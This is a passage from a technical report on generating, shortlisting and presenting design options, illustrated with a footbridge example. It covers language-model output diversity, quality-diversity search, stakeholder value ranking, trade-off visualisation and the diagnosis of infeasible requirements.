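Both teams examined metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of new answers from 15 models compared time to a river. The answers contained 37 different comparisons in total, but 26 of them appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. The models could produce the rarer ideas but seldom did when asked for a single answer.

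Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be, and people may also often compare time to a river, since the metaphor is very old. In design, too, a model that proposes only steel beams for a site reflects ordinary practice if ten engineers would all sketch steel, but it leaves out a common alternative if four of them would sketch timber. A town should check this for its own brief, because results on metaphors and mottoes may not carry over to bridges. It can do so by collecting a few human proposals before anyone sees the model's.

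The cause of the sameness is also unsettled. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether it comes from the original text, later training or models learning from each other's output. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that models collapse further at every stage of later training. This evidence fits the formula but does not show that rewards are the only cause.

### Changing the request

The easiest setting to change is the sampling temperature. Raising it makes unlikely choices more likely. At a temperature of 2, a model uses the square root of each probability, rescaled so that they add up to 1. If this applied to whole designs, the split between B and D would go from 99.3% and 0.7% to about 92% and 8%, and twenty samples would include D 79% of the time.

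But a language model writes a design in small pieces, and the temperature affects every piece. Suppose a bridge description has 200 pieces and each has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error. About 82% of the descriptions would be free of errors. If a higher temperature raises that chance to 1%, only 13% would be. The extra designs may then differ mainly because they are wrong. Jiang and colleagues note that high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. They also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, a rule that blocks the least likely pieces. The 61% figure comes from that test, so most pairs of answers were still very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result is weak evidence about other remedies, because people's ratings of min-p output show no gain in variety over ordinary sampling.

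Rewording the request gives a more mixed result. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings on 12 topics, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. That wording more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread. But when another language model sorted the answers by their main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the number of answers it could not classify roughly doubled. For bridges, the equivalent would be several vivid descriptions of the same steel beam. A team should count materials, forms and construction methods instead of measuring how different the text looks.

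Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. They reason that a model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but when asked for a set with probabilities it gives a typical set, which is closer to the range it learned from text. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly and recovered about two-thirds of the variety the model had before its later training. Asking only for low-probability answers, such as those below 10%, increased variety further. The researchers report no loss of factual accuracy or safety, but they found that quality falls if one request asks for too many answers.

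The probabilities in verbalized sampling may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions to compare verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 93% with the plain request and 87% with probabilities. For a smaller Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%. A team can therefore begin with a plain list. Stated probabilities do not show whether a bridge is valid or how well it performs, so each listed design needs the same structural checks as any other.

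Asking a model for a random choice is less reliable than asking it for a list. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests prompts meant to make random choices more reliable, including one stating that the model had answered 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. If a town wants a third of its proposals to be timber, it should have an ordinary program choose the material at random and put that choice in the request.

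Better still, the team can ask the model for designs of each kind in turn. The strategy table for the footbridge had 22 combinations of material, form and construction method, so asking for three designs of each would give 66 proposals. The model could not skip prefabricated timber, because one request would name it. The model may still repeat itself within each kind, and some proposals will fail the structural checks. The team can use those failures to see which kinds the model handles poorly and give those to an engineer.

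### Changing the training

A team that trains its own model can alter the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues first set a threshold for a good design. Among the good designs, the one that the starting model proposes most often becomes the anchor, and every good design receives:

new reward = anchor's reward + β × ln(anchor's starting probability ÷ this design's starting probability)

Suppose B and D both pass the threshold, B is the anchor with a reward of 1.00, and the starting model proposes B nine times as often as D. With β = 0.1, D's reward becomes 1.00 + 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.22. This exactly offsets B's ninefold advantage, so an ideally trained model would propose B and D equally often. Once D has passed the threshold, its original reward of 0.90 no longer matters. The threshold works like the slack in MGA, and someone has to justify it in the same way.

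In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with this reward gave both answers about equally often and kept the correct format. GX-Chen and colleagues also tried this method on models that propose drug molecules, with rewards for how strongly a molecule should bind to its target and how easily chemists could make it. The table shows averages over five runs on one of their two tasks.

| Reward threshold | Method | Different molecules above the threshold | Structurally distinct groups |
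|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Standard | 6,569 | 67 |
| 0.80 | Altered reward | 6,834 | 59 |
| 0.85 | Standard | 1,614 | 7 |
| 0.85 | Altered reward | 1,796 | 6 |

With the altered reward, the model found more good molecules but no more kinds of molecule. The reward counts each good molecule separately, so a hundred closely related molecules count a hundred times. A team that wants different kinds has to define them, as quality-diversity search does. The extra molecules are valid only according to the calculated reward, and laboratory tests would still have to confirm that they are.

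*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes the collapse, and that the penalty for leaving the starting model only pushes against it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. B and D would then make up about 53% and 47% of the output. However, poor designs would also appear if they earned any reward. Another hundred designs with a reward of 0.1 each would make up 84% of the output, so the reward for a bad design must be zero or very close to it.

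Another approach is to restore some of a model's layers to their state before the later training (*Not All Layers Need Tuning*, 2026). On questions with many correct answers, this gave the most variety of the methods the paper compared, and a high share of the answers stayed correct. It also worked when combined with verbalized sampling. All these methods require access to the model's internal values, which teams that rent a model through a website rarely have.

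### Storing what the model proposes

A team that cannot retrain the model can still keep its rare proposals. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has language models propose changes to computer programs and tests each new version automatically. It stores a varied set of past programs, using a method partly modelled on MAP-Elites, and uses them as starting points for later requests to the models.

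For the footbridge, a store would help most with a design like D, which makes up 0.7% of proposals. In a run of 1,000 proposals, D would almost certainly appear at least once, and about seven times on average. It would lose to B each time, but a store would keep it as the best prefabricated timber bridge so far, and the program could prompt the model to improve it. Later requests would then start from a timber design, which the model seldom proposes on its own.

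The store cannot keep a kind of design that the model never proposes, so a team should add a few hand-drawn designs at the start. The check that stored designs are valid is only as reliable as the automatic test. For a bridge, that test is either a slow simulation or a less reliable surrogate.

### Language models that steer an optimiser

Some methods give the language model a larger role in the search. Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, describe earlier systems in which it proposes every solution or stands in for the surrogate. In their own system, a conventional optimiser proposes the designs and a language model chooses among them. The task is to adjust a web page, for example its text size and number of adverts, to improve two measures such as speed and accuracy. Each round has four steps:

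1. The optimiser fits surrogates to the results so far and generates eight promising, varied candidates.
2. The designer can type a request, such as giving priority to speed.
3. The language model receives the request, past results and the predicted performance of all eight candidates. It picks one and writes a reason.
4. The designer tests that candidate, with or without changes, and the result goes back to the optimiser.

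Niwa and colleagues compared this conversational system with manual design and with an optimiser that accepted no requests. Eighteen people with experience of interface design or software each used all three. The optimiser on its own found the best trade-offs, measured by hypervolume. The difference between the conversational system and manual design could have been due to chance. People felt more in control with the conversational system than with the optimiser alone, and twelve of the eighteen preferred it to both of the others. Niwa and colleagues think the conversational system did worse than the optimiser because the language model did not always choose the most promising candidate.

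A second study, with twelve people, compared the system with one where designers mark regions the optimiser must avoid. Typing requests took less mental effort, but people felt more in control when they marked regions, partly because they could see what they had excluded. Both studies used simple formulas instead of real user tests, so they show more about how people experience these systems than about the quality of the designs.

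Requests in ordinary words can bring in concerns that are missing from the objectives. For the footbridge, the harbour master could ask for something that keeps boats moving. If the candidates listed their construction method, the language model might pick D, even though the optimiser did not account for river closure. Designers mostly use requests to describe results. Of the 187 requests in the two studies, 170 named an outcome and only 31 mentioned a particular setting.

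The language model can only choose from the eight candidates it receives. One participant asked for a score of at least 80 and got a design that didn't match. Niwa and colleagues explain that very specific requests tended to fail when no candidate met them. A designer who doesn't know that the model has only eight candidates to choose from could conclude that the goal is impossible.

The designer also does not see the seven candidates that the language model passes over in each round. The interface shows the chosen settings, the written reason and charts of the designs already tested. Fifteen rounds would generate 120 candidates, and the designer would see 15 of them. If someone asked only for low cost and carbon, D could be among the eight candidates in several rounds and never appear on the screen.

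The optimiser has already calculated predictions for all eight candidates, so showing them would need no further tests. The designer could see them as faint points on the chart, with the language model's choice highlighted, and could click any of them to test it instead. The system should also save every set of eight with the request and the choice, so the team can return to the untested ones.

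## Making a shortlist people can use

Once a program stores thousands of valid designs, the optimiser no longer discards Bridge D, but the council may still never see it. If a team stored 5,000 designs, a councillor who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 14 hours to read them all. Most people would sort by cost and read only the first screen, so they would be about as unlikely to see D as if the program had deleted it.

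Choice overload is the idea that having more options can make choosing harder or leave people less happy with their choice. There is little direct evidence of it in design searches. Bergup and colleagues mention an earlier energy study whose participants found a large set of alternatives difficult to interpret. In *How does agency impact human-AI collaborative design space exploration?*, Khan, Kaklis and Goucher-Lambert (2023) let 20 ship-design students browse a map of 30,000 computer-generated hulls. The students spent an average of 1.4 seconds on each hull they looked at, long enough to notice an odd shape but not to weigh a trade-off.

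Cutting the set down automatically causes a different problem, because engineers may not trust the result. Walton, Evans and colleagues (2024) report in *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?* that practising engineers in their earlier survey commonly distrusted automated design tools and wanted to remain a core part of the process. So people need a list they can read, and they need to be able to see how the team made it and undo the cuts.

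### Filters

A filter hides every design that fails a condition. Filters are easy to understand, and people can combine them. If a councillor asks for less than 600 tonnes of carbon and less than a week of river closure, D is the only one of the five footbridges left.

But a filter also hides near misses. If a councillor sets the cost slider to 3 million euros, D disappears for being 100,000 euros over, with no sign that it was there. To prevent this, the interface can list the nearest designs that each filter hides and how far they miss. This matters most when no design passes. With cost capped at 3 million euros and river closure at a week, the screen is blank, which could wrongly suggest that the town can't have a cheap bridge and an open river. If the screen showed that another 100,000 euros would buy a bridge that meets the closure limit, the council could discuss whether to spend it.

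Sliders can also stop people from choosing designs that wouldn't work. In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) built an interface for Longyearbyen, an Arctic town in Norway's Svalbard islands that has no power link to the mainland. The team calculated 56,050 energy systems in advance. Residents then used five sliders to set the spending on wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. Whenever someone moved a slider, the program recalculated the ranges of the other four, so nobody could choose a system that would leave the town without power.

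This works because the energy model is convex, so the program can blend stored systems into new valid ones. A footbridge interface could do no more than grey out combinations that have no stored design. It should show why each one is grey, since "no concrete truss" and "nobody has evaluated prefabricated steel" are very different reasons.

### One design from each group

Clustering groups similar designs so people can look at one prototype from each group. In a common version, the program starts with a few designs as prototypes and assigns every other design to the nearest one. It then tries other designs as prototypes and keeps any change that reduces the total distance between designs and their prototypes.

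Sorting the designs into three groups by their distance in rescaled cost and carbon puts A with B, C with D, and E alone. Both designs in a pair are equally central, so we need a tie-breaking rule to choose the prototype.

| Rule for choosing the prototype | Shortlist |
|---|---|
| Lowest cost | A, C, E |
| Lowest carbon | B, C, E |
| Shortest river closure | A or B, D, E |

The two rules that use only the optimiser's objectives remove D because its cost and carbon are almost the same as C's. If the program groups designs by material and construction method instead, C and D are in separate groups and both stay on the shortlist.

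A team can catch this kind of loss by printing the range of every quality within each group, including qualities not used to form the groups. For C and D, the entry would read "3.0 to 3.1 million euros, 560 to 570 tonnes, river closed for 2 to 42 days". No single prototype can represent that range of closure times. When a quality varies almost as much within a group as it does across the whole set, the team should split the group.

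The prototype should also be a real design. Some clustering methods describe a group by its average, but nobody has designed the average of C and D, a timber bridge that closes the river for 22 days.

### Designs as far apart as possible

Another approach is to choose the set whose two closest members are as far apart as possible. For two objectives, the usual distance is:

distance = √((difference in rescaled cost)² + (difference in rescaled carbon)²)

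The table shows the five best ways to pick three of the footbridges by this measure.

| Shortlist | Closest pair | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| A, D, E | A and D | 0.67 |
| A, C, E | A and C | 0.64 |
| B, D, E | B and D | 0.41 |
| B, C, E | B and C | 0.36 |
| A, B, E | A and B | 0.34 |

The winning set is A, D and E, so D displaces C even though C dominates it. The town may be glad to see D, but that is luck, since the method chose D only because its higher cost puts it further from A than C is. It would have chosen D even if D closed the river for 42 days like the others. B, the winner at equal weights, is left out because it is close to A.

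Bad designs distort the shortlist further because they are often far from everything else. If the useless 2,000-tonne bridge is still in the list, the method picks it along with A and E. If the team deletes that bridge but forgets to rescale carbon, the method picks A, C and E, by 0.52 to 0.49. A team should therefore remove designs that fall outside its agreed slack, then rescale the rest before measuring distances.

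Distance should include features as well as objectives. If river closure, rescaled from 0 to 1, is added to the formula as a third difference, the distance between C and D rises from 0.05 to 1.00. The best three are still A, D and E, but their closest pair is now 1.20 apart, compared with 0.64 for A, C and E. D is now chosen because of its river closure, the feature that makes it worth showing.

B is still missing from the shortlist, and even with four places the method leaves it out, picking A, C, D and E. Good compromises tend to lie between other designs, so a method that favours designs far from each other will tend to drop them. The team has to reserve places for these compromises and use distance to fill the rest.

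For the footbridge, A and E get reserved places as the cheapest and the cleanest designs, and B gets one because it is the best option at carbon prices that people might defend. D takes the fourth place because it is 1.08 from its nearest neighbour on the list, while C is only 0.36 from its own. C is left off the shortlist, but readers can still open it with one click.

| Bridge shown | Reason for showing it | Similar designs the reader can open |
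|---|---|---|
| A, steel truss | Lowest cost | None |
| B, steel beam | Best if a tonne of carbon is worth about 1,700 to 4,000 euros | The concrete bridge with the same cost and carbon |
| D, prefabricated timber | Closes the river for only 2 days | C, which costs 100,000 euros less but closes the river for 42 days |
| E, reclaimed steel | Lowest carbon | None |

Nobody needs this procedure for five bridge designs, since a council can read all five. With 5,000, the last column makes the cuts safe, because a resident who doesn't care about boats will want C and can find it without asking the team to run anything again.

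### Ranking by people's own values

Distance doesn't reflect what people want. Bergup and colleagues tried a more thorough method, which they call value-focused MGA, on the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. The campus uses about as much energy as 12,000 households.

They interviewed 16 people, including managers, staff, students, the owner of the buildings and a climate group. From the answers, they drew up 11 measures, such as running costs, land use and the number of lorries delivering fuel. For most measures, they identified the technologies that raise it and those that keep it low. The program then looked for plans with as much or as little of each group as possible, at five levels of slack between 1% and 30%. Together with ordinary MGA runs and the cheapest plan, this gave 691 plans.

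Twelve of the 16 took part in a second interview. Two of them answered jointly, so there were 11 sets of preferences. Each interview covered:

- how much each measure matters, given the range it covers across the plans
- how the value of an improvement changes along that range, for example whether the first million saved is worth more than the last
- how far a strength on one measure can make up for a weakness on another.

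The program combined the answers into one score per person for each plan:

total value = (sum of weight × value^γ)^(1/γ)

Each value runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and the weights add up to 1. When γ is 1, the score is an ordinary weighted sum. As γ falls, a plan with a serious weakness scores worse, whatever its strengths. Most participants rejected what a weighted sum implies, so Bergup and colleagues set γ to 0.2. The effect is large in the footbridge example, where cost and carbon have equal weights and higher scores are better.

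| Bridge | Total value, γ = 1 | Total value, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.03 |

With the same bridges and the same weights, C and D overtake A and E because A and E are each the worst of the five on one measure. A team that asks people only for weights has in effect chosen γ = 1 for them.

On the campus, no plan was in everybody's top tenth. The 11 people ranked the cheapest plan between 50th and 200th, and only three had it in their top tenth. But every plan in anyone's top tenth used the deep geothermal plant and the data centre's waste heat at full capacity. Electricity from the grid was the only thing that all 691 plans required. People disagreed mainly about whether biomass or electricity should supply the rest of the heat.

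That is a much better meeting agenda than a ranked list of 691 plans. Participants can accept the two heat sources and spend their time comparing biomass with electricity. The team also grouped participants by how similarly they ranked the plans, and these groups did not match the participants' institutions. Inviting one person from each department would therefore not guarantee that every point of view was represented.

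The ranking calls for some caution because some of the plans contained equipment that would never run, which made their investment and staffing figures very high. Bergup and colleagues left these plans out of one chart but calculated the range of each measure from all 691 plans. Stretched ranges can distort people's weights, much as the useless bridge distorted the footbridge scores. Some of the 691 plans are also identical, so a feature may look more common than it is.

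The list of measures also left out reliability, which several participants said was important but the model did not cover. Others suggested storing heat or recovering it from a nearby wastewater plant, but the team had no cost data for either. The rankings were calculated from interview answers, and nobody on the campus actually picked a plan, so the finding that people would pay more for other benefits is a prediction.

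### When residents choose for themselves

People in Longyearbyen did choose a design, although no money was at stake. Vågerö and colleagues approached residents in public places over five days in March 2024, and 126 of them, about 5% of the population, used the sliders to design an energy system. The screen showed seven results for each design: extra cost, electricity price, heat price, emissions, vulnerability to disruption, visual impact and land use. Afterwards, the residents named their priorities and said how much extra cost they would accept.

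The median design cost 91% more than the cheapest system. When asked directly, the same residents gave a median of 15%. Almost half had named the electricity price as a priority.

Vågerö and colleagues suggest that people wanted good results on many things at once, including cost, and may not have understood what the extra cost meant or who would pay it. The sliders may also have contributed, because they allowed systems up to 125% more expensive than the cheapest. Someone who left every slider near the middle could end up with an expensive system without wanting one. Nobody used a version with a lower cost limit, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

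The interface let residents act on their priorities. For six of the seven results, all except heat price, residents who named a result as a priority chose designs that did better on it, on average, than other residents' designs. But the people in a hurry had little chance to learn more, and as far as the researchers know, nobody read the information sheet. Some residents also wanted options that no slider offered, such as a return to coal, nuclear power or using less energy. The team had left out coal because of Norway's climate targets, but residents could not learn that from the sliders.

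A town that tries this with bridges could ask each person for a budget before showing any designs, then warn them when a choice goes over it. It could also show the extra cost per household. In a town of 10,000 households, choosing D instead of A adds 110 euros per household, which is easier to judge than "55% more than the cheapest".

### Labelling one design as recommended

A team worried about overload may want to mark one design on the shortlist as recommended. *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) tested how much such advice sways people. The 90 participants, mostly engineering students, each saw 30 pairs of jet engine brackets and had to choose the better one in each pair. The screen showed each bracket's weight and how far it moved under load, and marked one as a model's suggestion.

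The researchers sorted 381 brackets into layers, as NSGA-II does, and called a bracket better if it was in an earlier layer. The suggestions did not come from a real model. They were right 71% of the time for pairs from different layers and random for pairs from the same layer, where neither bracket was better overall.

In the experiment with two objectives, people were sceptical of the suggestions when one bracket was better. They followed 57% of them and chose correctly 76% of the time, slightly more often than the model did. But when neither bracket was better, they followed the random suggestion 78% of the time. Only about half followed it when the two brackets were nearly identical. They relied on it most when one bracket was much lighter and the other much stiffer, a choice between priorities that no model can make for them.

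A second experiment added printing time as a third objective, and people followed the random suggestions only about 45% of the time, no different from chance. The extra objective may have given them a way to decide for themselves. However, this experiment took place two years later with different participants and different pairs of brackets, so the cause is uncertain. Half of the participants also saw an example meant to explain each suggestion, but it made no measurable difference.

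Scoring by layers can count a reasonable preference as an error. Among the footbridges, A is in the first layer and D is in the second, so this method would count a preference for D over A as wrong, even though D emits 230 tonnes less carbon. Some of the participants' errors were probably reasonable preferences of this kind, since many said they put strength first. The result for random suggestions is more robust, because it held when Nandy and colleagues treated brackets within 1% or 5% of a layer as part of it, although the effect was weaker at 5%.

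If a town's shortlist called B "recommended" and said nothing about E, many councillors would probably choose B for that reason alone, without ever discussing the trade-off between cost and carbon. The shortlist table's range of carbon prices for B is safer because a councillor can disagree with it. Nandy and colleagues tested only pairs. A label might have more influence on a list of ten, where comparing everything is harder, but nobody has shown that here.

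### Whether more options lead to better decisions

Khan and colleagues compared free browsing with two methods in which an optimiser does part of the work. Each of 20 students used all three to look for a container-ship hull that was novel and had low wave resistance, the drag caused by the waves a ship makes.

| Method | What the student did | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Free browsing | Explored the map of hulls and kept five | 5 |
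| Shared control | Chose a favourite from each small set, after which the program searched near it | 11 |
| Optimiser-led | Chose from the program's five best hulls and adjusted the weight on resistance | 10 |

Free browsing led to the most varied choices but the highest resistance. Shared control gave the lowest average resistance, slightly lower than the optimiser-led method. 55% of the students thought shared control was best at finding hulls that were both diverse and good, though 70% found free browsing the most engaging.

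The comparison was uneven, so it doesn't establish that shared control is the best compromise. During free browsing, students saw a hull's resistance only if they clicked a button, so they had less reason to select for it. The other two methods steered each new set towards earlier choices, which reduces variety by design. Khan and colleagues also measured variety differently, using the five final choices for free browsing and the choice from every round for the other methods. Their figures for the number of hulls viewed are inconsistent. They report an average of 1,630 for free browsing, or 601 excluding one student who viewed 6,776, but excluding one of 20 students should leave an average of about 1,360.

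Shared control also has a drawback that these results don't measure. After each round, the program removes the parts of the design space that are unlike the chosen hull. A councillor who picked a steel bridge in the first round could lose every timber bridge before the harbour master had raised any concerns about boats. Any tool that narrows the options step by step should save each stage and let people go back.

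Walton and colleagues tested whether a varied set of good suggestions works better than a random one. In their online game, a player and an evolutionary algorithm design a virtual car to travel as far as possible. Three screens showed the best cars of different kinds, selected with MAP-Elites, and a fourth showed cars picked at random from those already tested. The study recorded 808 sessions, and in half of them the player just watched the algorithm work.

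Among active players, those who opened a suggestion screen improved their car by 373% on average, against 197% for the rest. The suggestions may not have caused this difference, because players chose whether to open the screens, and those who did stayed for about 23 minutes instead of 9. Longer sessions brought bigger improvements in every group, so keen players may have done more of everything.

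A laboratory study with 12 engineering students compared one MAP-Elites screen with the random one. Every student who used any suggestions took more from the MAP-Elites screen. But when asked which screen was better, four students mostly favoured MAP-Elites, five mostly favoured the random screen and three were divided. Walton and colleagues found no convincing evidence that MAP-Elites suggestions helped the design process more than random ones.

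The students who liked the random screen tended to be exploring, and some learnt from cars that performed badly. One deliberately picked poor cars to try out new ideas. A shortlist for an early meeting could therefore include two or three random designs from the archive, clearly labelled. Students also complained that the suggestions kept changing and that nobody had explained what the screens contained. Both problems are easy to fix. The list should not change while people are reading it, and each design should have a note explaining why it was included.

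*The effect of targeting both quantitative and qualitative objectives* (Saadi, Chong and Yang, 2024) reports the most encouraging result. In laboratory experiments at MIT, 34 participants worked on a design task with and without generative design tools, aiming for both a measurable goal and good looks. With the tools, their designs varied more in appearance and covered more of the range of possible results. Participants said they could leave the measurable goal to the tool and concentrate on the rest. This supports keeping the look of a bridge on a list for people to judge. However, a more varied set of designs is not necessarily better, and the evidence that participants could concentrate on the rest is self-reported.

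Wider sets seem to change what people choose. The cheapest energy system for Longyearbyen contains no solar power or hydrogen storage, but most residents chose to put considerable money into both. We don't know whether their choices were better, because none of these studies gave one group a wide selection of designs and a similar group a narrow selection of the same designs, then checked which group was happier with its decision.

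A town could run a small trial of this kind before a consultation. It could randomly split 40 residents into two equal groups. The first would see bridges A, B, C and E with only their cost and carbon, and the second would see A, B, D and E with river closure as well. After choosing, everyone would see full details of all five bridges and could change their choice. If many people in the first group switch to D, the front left out a bridge they wanted. With 20 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference, but that is what the town most needs to know about.

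## Reporting trade-offs and unresolved conflicts

A shortlist gives the council a few bridges to discuss. The accompanying report usually recommends one, and people need enough information to disagree. "Bridge B is best, with a score of 0.425" gives a councillor who cares about boats no basis for objecting, because the score ignores river closure and combines cost and carbon using unstated weights.

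### What the report should contain

For each option, the report should give:

- the value of every objective in its original units, before any rescaling or weighting
- the likely error in each value
- the features that set the option apart, such as its material or a short river closure.

It should also list the qualities that nobody modelled and explain why the team left out each group of designs.

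Raw values matter because people may not know what they want until they see the options. *Visual Analysis for Multi-Attribute Choice* (Cibulski, 2024) describes preferences as forming gradually while people choose. A councillor may start to care about river closure only after seeing that D closes the river for 2 days and the others for 42. If the report contains only scores, that councillor can't rework them to reflect that concern. Software may not help much, since *From Information to Choice* (Oral et al., 2023) reviewed 88 visualisation tools for decision-making and found a notable lack of tools that accommodate people's preferences or help to draw them out.

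The report should give a more specific reason than "not selected" for leaving out a group of designs. The designs may have failed a limit, lost to another design on every objective, closely resembled one on the list, or never been evaluated. A reader's objection would depend on the reason. Someone who wants a prefabricated steel bridge should ask for a simulation if nobody evaluated one, but should ask who set the limit if the bridge failed it. The report should also name the best design in each group and state how far it fell short, since "too expensive" could mean 3% over budget or 300%.

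### Exchange rates between options

An exchange rate is the amount of one objective that people give up for each unit of another. In the weighted-sum example, the exchange rate between cost and carbon is about 1,670 euros per tonne from A to B, 11,670 from B to C and 2,780 from C to E.

Under a 600-tonne cap, the town can't choose B, and C is the cheapest bridge left. The rate from B to C, which makes C look like poor value, is then irrelevant, and only the rate from C to E still matters. A council should choose E if it would pay more than 2,780 euros for each further tonne saved, and C if it only wants to meet the cap.

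*Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) gives a similar warning about anonymised data, where making the data more useful also increases the privacy risk. It uses exchange rates to summarise how much privacy risk comes with each gain in usefulness, but not to rank the options, because an option with a low rate is not necessarily the best overall.

The report can avoid favouring one way of choosing by showing when each bridge would win under several.

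| Bridge | Best at these carbon prices (euros per tonne) | Cheapest under these carbon caps (tonnes) | Lowest carbon within these budgets (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below 1,670 | 800 or more | 2.0 to 2.29 |
| B | 1,670 to 4,050 | 620 to 799 | 2.3 to 2.99 |
| C | None | 560 to 619 | 3.0 to 3.99 |
| E | Above 4,050 | 200 to 559 | 4.0 or more |

D doesn't appear because none of these rules involves river closure. Moving from C to D costs 2,500 euros for each day of closure avoided, but that figure leaves out D's extra 10 tonnes of carbon. If a tonne is worth 3,000 euros, each day avoided costs 3,250 euros with carbon included. When there are three or more objectives, the report should state what happens to the others whenever it quotes a rate between two.

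Exchange rates can also be much less certain than the figures behind them. Suppose every carbon estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5%. The saving from B to C is then 60 tonnes, give or take 42, and there is about an 8% chance that C saves no carbon. One standard deviation either way puts the rate anywhere from about 6,900 to 38,000 euros per tonne, so printing "11,667 euros per tonne" without a range would give a false impression of precision. The saving from C to E is much larger than its error, so the same range for that rate is only about 2,600 to 3,000 euros per tonne.

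### Tables and charts

A table works for five bridges, but a team presenting fifty may want a chart. A scatter plot of cost against carbon shows the shape of the trade-off front well, but *Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization of Large-Diameter Si Floating-Zone Crystal Growth* points out that scatter plots obscure any objective that isn't on an axis. Here, D would look like a slightly worse version of C unless the days of closure were printed next to each point.

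Another option is a separate scatter plot for each pair of objectives. According to *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation* (2019), this takes at least m(m − 1)/2 plots for m objectives, which is 3 plots for three objectives and 28 for eight.

A parallel-coordinates plot gives each objective its own vertical axis and draws each design as a line across all of them. *How to Read Many-Objective Solution Sets in Parallel Coordinates* (2017) examines whether the order of the axes matters. It does for the footbridges. If closure is a middle axis, the lines for A, B, C and E all meet at 42 days, and readers can't tell them apart on the other side without colours. If closure is the last axis, the lines end there, and D's stands out because it alone drops to 2 days.

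These plots become cluttered quickly. *Visualisation with treemaps and sunbursts in many-objective optimisation* includes one with 50 solutions that are mostly impossible to tell apart. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) notes that interactive filters help. It also describes methods that compress many objectives into a two-dimensional map, but warns that these can disconnect people from the original objectives. A councillor could see that two bridge designs are far apart on such a map without knowing whether they differ in cost or carbon.

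Kanjanabose, Abdul-Rahman and Chen (2015), in *A Multi-task Comparative Study on Scatter Plots and Parallel Coordinates Plots*, tested how well 42 people read tables, scatter plots and parallel coordinates plots. Each display showed four values for each of eight items. People looked up single values fastest in tables. They were most accurate with parallel coordinates when looking for groups, unusual items or large changes over time, although scatter plots did about as well on the easier questions about groups and unusual items. The result for changes over time is of little relevance to design reports, because cost, carbon and closure are not a sequence. But the result for unusual items suggests that a parallel coordinates plot would help people notice D.

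Evidence is mixed on which displays help people choose a design, as opposed to noticing it. In *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, people chose holiday packages using tables, sets of scatter plots or parallel coordinates. The three were comparable on most measures, but tables had a slight advantage and led to faster decisions. *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) compared four types of chart, but no tables, and found no strong difference in accuracy. People were faster with heat maps, which show values as colours. The results also suggested a limit to how many dimensions people take into account, so they may not use extra objectives added to a chart.

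*Evaluating Multivariate Visualizations as Multi-objective Decision Aids* found parallel coordinates more effective than a plain table. It measured how well people understood the trade-offs, whereas the holiday study checked whether their choices matched their stated priorities, which may explain part of the disagreement. The display that people use fastest may also not be the one they find most comfortable. In *An Experimental Comparison of Two Interactive Visualization Methods for Multicriteria Portfolio Selection*, Kiesling, Gettinger and colleagues reported that people found parallel coordinates easier than heat maps and felt less conflict about their decision.

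D would also count as a worse choice under the definition some studies use. Oprean, Spence and colleagues, in *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems*, had 142 people make nine decisions about a polluted lake and paid them more the closer they came to the trade-off front. A participant who preferred a design like D for reasons outside the model would have earned less.

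A table is the safest choice for a shortlist because readers can check every number in it. A parallel-coordinates plot is more useful for exploring dozens of designs, if readers can filter the lines and open the underlying table.

### Requirements that cannot all be met

Sometimes no design meets every requirement. Suppose the council asks for a bridge that costs at most 2.5 million euros, emits at most 600 tonnes of carbon and closes the river for at most 60 days. Designs A and B emit too much carbon, and C, D and E cost too much. If the program reports only that it found no valid design, the council might relax all three limits when relaxing one would be enough.

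A conflict set, or irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), is a group of requirements that no design can meet together, although some design can meet the rest if any one is removed. A simple way to find one is the deletion method, which *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) credits to Chinneck and Dravnieks. The program removes each requirement in turn, puts it back if some design can now meet the rest, and otherwise leaves it out. The requirements it puts back form the conflict set.

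| Requirement removed | Bridges that meet the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at most 2.5 million euros | C, D, E | Put it back |
| Carbon at most 600 tonnes | A, B | Put it back |
| Closure at most 60 days | None | Leave it out |

The conflict is between cost and carbon and doesn't involve the closure limit. The council can raise the carbon cap to 620 tonnes and build B, or raise the budget to 3.0 million euros and build C. The cap would rise by about 3% and the budget by 20%, but the smaller increase isn't necessarily better. If the 600-tonne cap is a legal limit, only the budget can change.

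Reporting only the smallest change may also hide a better option. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) criticises most existing methods for focusing on minimal changes and often overlooking users' preferences and the original objectives. If the council is willing to raise the budget to 3.0 million euros for C, it should also hear about D.

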